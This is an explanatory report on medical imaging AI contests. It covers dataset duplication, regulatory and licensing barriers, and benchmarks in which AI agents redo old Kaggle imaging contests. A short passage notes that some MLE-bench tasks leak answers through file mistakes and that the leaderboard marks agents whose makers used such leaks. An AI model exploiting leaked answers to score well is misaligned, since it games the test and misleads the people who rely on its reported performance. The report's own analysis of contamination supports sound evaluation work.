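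A regulator also requires things that a contest does not produce. The FDA judges a particular version of a program for a stated purpose, kind of patient and user. A company usually has to show that its program is about as safe and effective as a similar device already on the market, called the predicate. The FDA's letter on *EFAI Bonesuite XR Bone Age Pro Assessment System* (2024), for example, cleared a Taiwanese company's bone age software by this route as a class II device, the middle of three risk classes. Rho went through the "de novo" route, which is for devices without a predicate. In either case, the company remains responsible for the product after the sale, whereas a Kaggle team usually breaks up after the deadline.

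Data licences can also be an obstacle to commercial use. Colak and colleagues released the embolism scans for noncommercial use, as the PANDA organisers did with their biopsy images. These terms may also cover networks trained on the data, so a company might prefer to collect its own data and retrain, even if a winning entry's code is free.

A hospital has to connect the program to its image archive, set a threshold for its own patients and decide what a radiologist should do with a warning. It also needs to know whether the program improves anything. Hahlbohm and colleagues call for prospective studies, which follow new patients as they arrive, to measure the effect on reporting time, accuracy and radiologists' workload. All six studies in Suleman and colleagues' review used existing scans, and none reported use in a clinic.

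How useful a program is could depend on the task the hospital gives it. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning to Detect Cervical Spine Fractures Missed by Radiologists on CT*, tested the seven winning programs from the neck fracture challenge on fractures that radiologists had missed. This is closer to work as a second reader, where a program is useful only if it detects what the first reader missed. A program that moves urgent scans to the top of the reading list helps most when the queue is long.

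In August 2026 Pan and Kitamura, two of the contests' most successful participants, told RSNA that they were somewhat disappointed that the field had not made more progress. Pan said that the contests produce many interesting solutions, "but there are so many barriers to implementation". He thinks part of the problem is the choice of contest questions. In most contests, entrants have had to detect one urgent finding, and hospitals have used commercial products that do this largely to sort the reading list.

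Pan would like contests that lead towards a general assistant for radiologists. RSNA's knee contest, which covered twelve findings, was a step in this direction, and RSNA also plans an abdominal contest intended as a lasting benchmark. A model that covers more findings would be useful on more scans, but each finding would need its own threshold and a test at other hospitals. The trauma and haemorrhage results suggest that rare findings would again be the hardest to get right.

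## Reuse of the datasets and tasks after the contests

After a contest closes, RSNA releases labelled training scans, and other researchers keep using them for years. Errol Colak told RSNA that the contest datasets are often among the first or most substantial public ones on their subject. Researchers can train models on them if they lack access to a hospital archive, or use them to test models trained on their own scans. Since 2024, AI developers have also reused whole contests, including the task and the scoring formula, to test whether AI programs can do the entrants' work.

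After the contests, people repeatedly copy, relabel and merge the scans, and a later user may not know that two datasets contain the same patients.

### From the NIH archive to the COVID-19 collections

In 2017 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) released more than 112,000 chest radiographs of about 31,000 patients, with labels that software had extracted from the written reports. For the 2018 pneumonia contest, radiologists drew boxes on about 30,000 of these images. A year later, SIIM's pneumothorax contest used images from the same archive, with outlines of the trapped air. The same radiograph can therefore appear in three public datasets, with a different file name in each and labels that may contradict each other.

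If two contests had drawn 30,000 and 15,000 images at random from the archive, about 4,000 images would be in both. The real contests did not choose at random, so the true overlap may be quite different. Even if identical images were removed, different images of the same person could still end up in both the training and test data, because the archive has between three and four radiographs per patient.

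When COVID-19 appeared, researchers had few radiographs of patients with the disease, and many took images of other people for comparison from RSNA's contest. Most of the healthy and non-COVID pneumonia images in COVIDx, a collection released in 2020 with the COVID-Net model, came from the contest. The COVID-19 Radiography Database, a popular collection on Kaggle, also came to include contest images. Someone who trained a model on one collection and tested it on the other might not realize that some of the test images were already in the training data.

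Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021) call such collections "Frankenstein datasets" in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning*, a review of models that diagnose COVID-19 or predict its course. They describe cases in which someone merged several datasets without realising that one already contained another. For their review, they found 2,212 studies from the first nine months of 2020 and examined 62 in detail after screening for quality. They judged none of the models fit for clinical use, because of flawed methods, biased data or both.

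The effect of duplicates on a score is easy to estimate. If a share d of the test images also appears in the training data, and a model has memorised those images perfectly, then:

measured accuracy = d + (1 − d) × true accuracy

If a model's true accuracy is 80% and a fifth of the test set duplicates training images it has memorised, its measured accuracy is 84%. Duplicates raise the score more for a model that memorises more, so the worse of two models can rank first.

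Merged collections had a second fault, which removing duplicates does not fix. The COVID-19 images came from different hospitals than the comparison images, so a model could separate the two groups by recognising the source. Some studies took their comparison images from a collection of images of children aged one to five, which meant a model could do well by telling children from adults.

The NIH radiographs are still in use. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a chest radiograph contest whose training images came from PadChest, a Spanish collection. The organisers tested the models on PadChest-GR, a radiologist-reviewed part of PadChest, after removing any overlap in patients or studies between the two sets. For a small external test on six rare findings, they used NIH images that they had radiologists label again.

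Two radiologists reviewed 159 candidate images. Both saw at least one of the six findings in 30 images, and only one of them did in another 53. A third radiologist confirmed 49 of those 53, which gave a test set of 79 images. The first two agreed on only 36% of the images in which either saw a finding, so the new labels are open to doubt. The NIH images have also been public since 2017. If a team started from a network already trained on public chest radiographs, that training may have included these images.

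### Altered copies and duplicate moles

Much of the copying happens on Kaggle and Hugging Face, where any user can upload a dataset. *Copycats* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues, 2024), a study of medical datasets on such platforms, found duplicates, vague licences, missing information about the images and a lack of permanent identifiers. If a dataset has no permanent identifier, a paper that names it may not show which version its researchers used.

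A smaller copy of a large CT dataset is faster to download, and a copy in an everyday image format is easier to open than the original hospital files. But shrinking an image can erase a thin fracture line, and converting the file usually removes its header. If the patient codes are lost too, the next user can't keep all of a patient's images in the same part of a split, and may not even know that the dataset has several images per patient.

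The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) ran a contest every year from 2016 to 2020, including the 2020 SIIM-ISIC melanoma contest. It reused many images, so merging the years to get more training data also adds duplicates. In *Analysis of the ISIC image datasets*, Cassidy, Kendrick and colleagues (2022) found duplicates within years, between years, and between training and test sets. They removed 14,310 duplicates from the combined training data. Their best model then had an AUC of 0.80, though they were aiming for a clean baseline, not the highest possible score.

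### Contest scans as an outside test

Contest data can also serve as the external test for a model developed elsewhere. *AI-Based Pulmonary Embolism Detection* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-step program developed on scans from one South Korean hospital. The first step marks everything that might be a clot, and the second discards lymph nodes, veins and image faults that look like clots. On the hospital's own validation scans, the second step cut false alarms from 0.33 to 0.23 per scan, while sensitivity per patient fell from 92% to 89%.

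The outside test used 100 scans from RSNA's 2020 embolism dataset, half of them with a clot. Instead of relying on the contest labels, two radiologists with 9 and 12 years of experience annotated all the scans again, so that the labels followed the same standard as the hospital's. The test would have needed new annotations in any case, because the program counts as correct if the centre of its mark falls inside the outline of a real clot, and RSNA's organisers had decided against outlining clots.

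This is more careful than downloading the labels and calculating a score, but the sample is small and fairly clean. With only 50 patients who had clots, a sensitivity of 90% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Lee and colleagues also excluded scans with weak contrast dye or severe artefacts, which a hospital would still have to read. Two of the six researchers work for the company that makes the program.

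### Old contests as tests for AI agents

An AI agent here is a language model that writes a program, runs it, reads the errors and scores, and tries again without human help. To measure how well agents do this, OpenAI researchers turned 75 old Kaggle contests into a benchmark, *MLE-bench*. They started from 5,673 finished contests, dropped those run by ordinary users, and screened the remaining 586 by hand. An agent gets the contest description and training data, and normally has 24 hours and one graphics processor.

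Its score is then compared with the contest's private leaderboard. In a contest with at least 1,000 teams, a score in the top 10% earns a bronze medal and one in the top 5% earns a silver. Roughly the top ten teams earn gold, plus one more for every 500 teams.

Five of the 75 tasks come from RSNA and SIIM: brain tumours (2021), neck fractures (2022), mammography (2023), melanoma (2020) and COVID-19 (2021). The original test labels are still secret, so the researchers made new test sets from the public training data, by default using 10% of it. The new test sets have about 59 patients for brain tumours, 200 for neck fractures and 1,200 for mammography. For melanoma, the researchers used two of the 16 files of training images. Patients in that contest had 16 images each on average, so unless the files kept each patient's images together, moles from the same person are in both the training and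 the test data.

The rebuilt test sets make the medals less exact than they look, because the agent is scored on one group of patients and the medal thresholds come from another, whereas all teams in a real contest are scored on the same patients. RSNA has also often given test scans more readings than training scans, so a test set cut from training data can have less reliable labels than the original.

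Agents have improved quickly on the benchmark as a whole. In the original 2024 tests, the best one won a medal in 16.9% of its attempts. In August 2026, *ScienceFlow* (2026), from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, reported 70.2%. Li, Murtadha and colleagues (2026) reported in *Praxist* that their system won medals on 60 of the 75 tasks (80%), 49 of them gold. For comparison, they ran the coding agent Claude Code with the model Opus 4.8, which won 55 medals. Model use cost $38,370 for Claude Code and $3,054 for their own system.

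The imaging tasks have gone less well. Kenia, Zhang and Rajpurkar (2025), in *ReX-MLE*, ran three agents on them, once with the contest material alone and once with the first-place team's description of its method. The table gives the best of the three in each case, and ScienceFlow's average over three runs:

| Task and measure | Human reference | 2025 agents | 2025 agents with the winner's method | *ScienceFlow* | Medal for ScienceFlow in any run |
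|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma (AUC) | 0.945 | 0.879 | 0.881 | 0.935 | Yes |
| Brain tumour gene (AUC) | 0.600 | 0.540 | 0.547 | 0.616 | Yes |
| Neck fracture (log loss, lower is better) | 0.276 | 0.563 | 0.656 | 0.561 | No |
| Mammography (probabilistic F1) | 0.490 | 0.056 | 0.120 | 0.123 | No |
| COVID-19 (average precision) | 0.623 | 0.236 | 0.393 | 0.453 | No |

For melanoma, *MLZero* (2025) gives a bronze threshold of 0.9370 and a gold threshold of 0.9455, which matches the human reference. ScienceFlow's average was below bronze, so at least one run passed the threshold and at least one did not. Another agent, described in *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026), won bronze with 0.9373. About 1.8% of the contest's training images show a melanoma, so the rebuilt test set should have about 73 melanoma images. Hanley and McNeil's formula then gives a standard error of about 0.02 for an AUC near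 0.937. This is more than twice the gap between bronze and gold, so the colour of a medal on this task means very little.

The brain tumour medal means even less. The agent earned it after about 35 minutes, and it did about as well as the best human teams mainly because they had failed too. The scans contain little, if any, information about what the models had to predict. With 59 patients, the score of a model that only guesses has a standard error of about 0.08, so such a model would reach the human reference of 0.60 about one time in ten.

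On neck fractures and mammography, ScienceFlow was still far behind the human teams. Part of the mammography gap may come from the scoring formula, probabilistic F1, which gives higher scores to hard yes-or-no answers than to raw probabilities. ScienceFlow also ran on an inexpensive language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview, which cost less than five dollars for each of these tasks. These scores are therefore not an upper limit on what agents could do in 2026.

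### Have the models seen the answers?

Kaggle's winners usually publish their methods, and language models are trained on large parts of the internet. An agent's training data may therefore include the winning methods for the contest it is attempting. The data could even include the labels of the rebuilt test set, since these were once public training labels. *MLE-bench* reports that an early version of GPT-4 could reproduce several rows of a well-known beginners' dataset on Kaggle.

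They tested for this kind of contamination in two ways with GPT-4o. First, they measured how familiar the model was with each contest's page and most popular discussions by calculating the probability it assigned to each successive piece of the text. Familiarity did not correlate with the agent's score. Then they rewrote all 75 descriptions to hide which contest they described. The agent won medals in 8.4% of attempts with the disguised descriptions and 8.5% with the originals. They also compared the agent's code with the 50 leading public notebooks for each contest and found no plagiarism.

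These results are reassuring about GPT-4o but provide little evidence about newer models, as *MLE-bench* acknowledges. An agent that seldom wins a medal may be unable to use what it has read. The experiment by Kenia and colleagues fits this explanation. The three agents attempted each of the five RSNA and SIIM tasks with and without the winner's method, giving 15 comparisons. They did better with the method in seven and worse in seven, and in the last one they failed both times. A more capable agent might gain a good deal from the same information.

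How much this matters depends on the purpose of the test. A hospital that wants a working fracture model would not mind if an agent copied a published method. But a model made that way would not show that the agent could win a new contest on a disease with no published solution. A live contest tests that better, because no winning solution exists when the agent starts.

Mistakes in the files of some tasks also reveal answers. The code page of *MLE-bench* lists several such tasks, including one on kidney tissue, and its leaderboard marks agents whose makers say they used such leaks. None of the listed faults affects the five RSNA and SIIM tasks. The researchers plan a corrected version but have delayed the fixes so that older results stay comparable.

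### Agents on other imaging contests

Kenia and colleagues also built their own benchmark of 20 tasks, mostly on outlining, from ten contests on the Grand Challenge website. None of these is an RSNA Kaggle contest. The three agents, running mainly on GPT-5, placed at the 0th percentile on most tasks. They were compared with only the ten best human entries, so even finishing eleventh counts as the 0th percentile. But many of the scores were poor. On stroke lesions, for example, the best agent had a Dice score of 0.04, compared with 0.79 for the human reference.

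Seven months later, *Towards Autonomous and Auditable Medical Imaging Model Development* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reported much better results with a system called AMID. AMID first examines the scans and looks for suitable medical tools, such as nnU-Net, then has several agents try different methods at once. A separate reviewer program checks how each attempt split the data and calculated its score before the result counts. With GPT-5.5 and 24 hours per task, AMID beat the earlier agents on 19 of the 20 tasks and tied on the other. Its Dice score on stroke lesions was 0.71.

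AMID matched or exceeded the human reference on four tasks: finding diseased teeth, outlining cells, detecting cell nuclei of ten types and rating the quality of CT images. It was far behind on others. Its accuracy in determining which small arteries were present in brain CT scans was 33%, compared with 73% for the human reference.

Liu and colleagues call the human comparison approximate, because the human scores come from the contests' secret test sets and AMID's come from re-split public data. AMID also had less training data than the human teams, but it could use networks that others had already trained on medical images, as it did with Cellpose-SAM for cells. If developers trained such a network on a contest's public images, it has already learned from images that are now in the test set. Checking the language model for contamination would not reveal this.

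The researchers attribute the gains to how AMID organises its search. To support this, they also ran the three older agents with GPT-5.5 on three of the tasks. On teeth, the older agents still scored no more than 0.08, compared with AMID's 0.49, so the design mattered there. On skin tumour tissue, however, switching to GPT-5.5 raised the best older agent's Dice score from 0.00 to 0.52, compared with AMID's 0.56 using the same model, so most of the improvement on that task came from the language model.

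### RSNA's benchmark for language models

Much of this trouble arises because contest data were public before anyone used them as a test. RSNA has started to build test sets that should stay useful for longer. *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (Wei, Flanders and colleagues, 2026) describes the first, REVEAL-CXR. It has 200 chest radiograph studies for testing language models that can also read images. RSNA released 100 in January 2026 and keeps the other 100 for its own tests.

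The images came from 13,735 studies, with their reports, in an unreleased part of a US imaging registry. GPT-4o extracted the abnormal findings from each report, and a smaller language model, Phi-4-Reasoning, matched them to a list of 12 labels, such as pneumothorax and lung nodule. The team then picked 1,000 studies with at least one label, favouring those with several. Seventeen chest radiologists from four countries reviewed the suggested labels alongside the images, without seeing the reports. For each study, three of them independently chose "Agree All", "Agree Mostly" or "Disagree".

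The team excluded 619 of the 1,000 studies because most of the readers did not fully agree with the suggested labels. This left 381 candidates for the benchmark. The team kept all 123 that showed a less common finding, added the 77 of the rest with the most findings, and divided these 200 studies at random.

Wei and colleagues report a kappa of 0.622 for the readers' choice between full agreement and anything less, and call it substantial. But they compared each reader with the majority of the three, which included that reader's own vote. Three people tossing coins would have a kappa of 0.5 by this measure. A kappa of 0.622 implies that all three readers gave the same answer for only about 45% of the studies, and that the kappa between any two of them would be about 0.25. The question was strict, since a single doubtful finding was enough to withhold full agreement. The kappa with the majority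 was about 0.75 or higher for most individual findings, but for airspace opacity, the cloudy areas typical of pneumonia, it was 0.484, close to the coin-toss level.

The selection also limits what the benchmark can measure. Every study has at least one of the 12 findings, so the benchmark can't show how often a model raises a false alarm on a healthy patient. It leaves out studies on which the readers disagreed with the suggestions, although Wei and colleagues call difficult cases valuable for testing. The readers may also have accepted some labels that they would not have thought of on their own. With 100 studies, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Hiatal hernia and enlarged lymph nodes each appear in fewer than ten studies.

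The method did save the radiologists from starting with a blank form, and the team sees it as a way to build larger benchmarks. Withholding half of the studies is more important. Developers can't train on images they never receive, so a good result on those 100 studies is less likely to come from memorization. This protection is weaker for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, because RSNA would have to send the images there to test it.

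### A library and a lasting contest

RSNA also runs the Annotated Library of AI Systems (ATLAS), an online catalogue with standard descriptions of models and datasets. RSNA recommends it to readers who want to know how AI systems perform outside the contests. Such a catalogue could help with the problem of undocumented copies if each entry recorded where the images came from and which version of the dataset a model had used.

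RSNA next plans a contest on abdominal triage, which means sorting scans so that a radiologist reads the most urgent ones first. It intends the contest to be a benchmark for "durable, standardized evaluation beyond a single competition". This purpose is close to the one Pan considers too narrow, but unlike the earlier contests, a lasting test would make scores from different years comparable, so researchers could measure progress on one task.

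A permanent benchmark also needs more protection than an ordinary contest, because teams submit to it for years, whereas Kaggle's private test set decides the ranking only once. The organisers could limit how often a team may submit and report only clear improvements, as the Ladder does. They could also add new scans each year and keep some of the old ones, to check whether higher scores come from better models or from an easier test.
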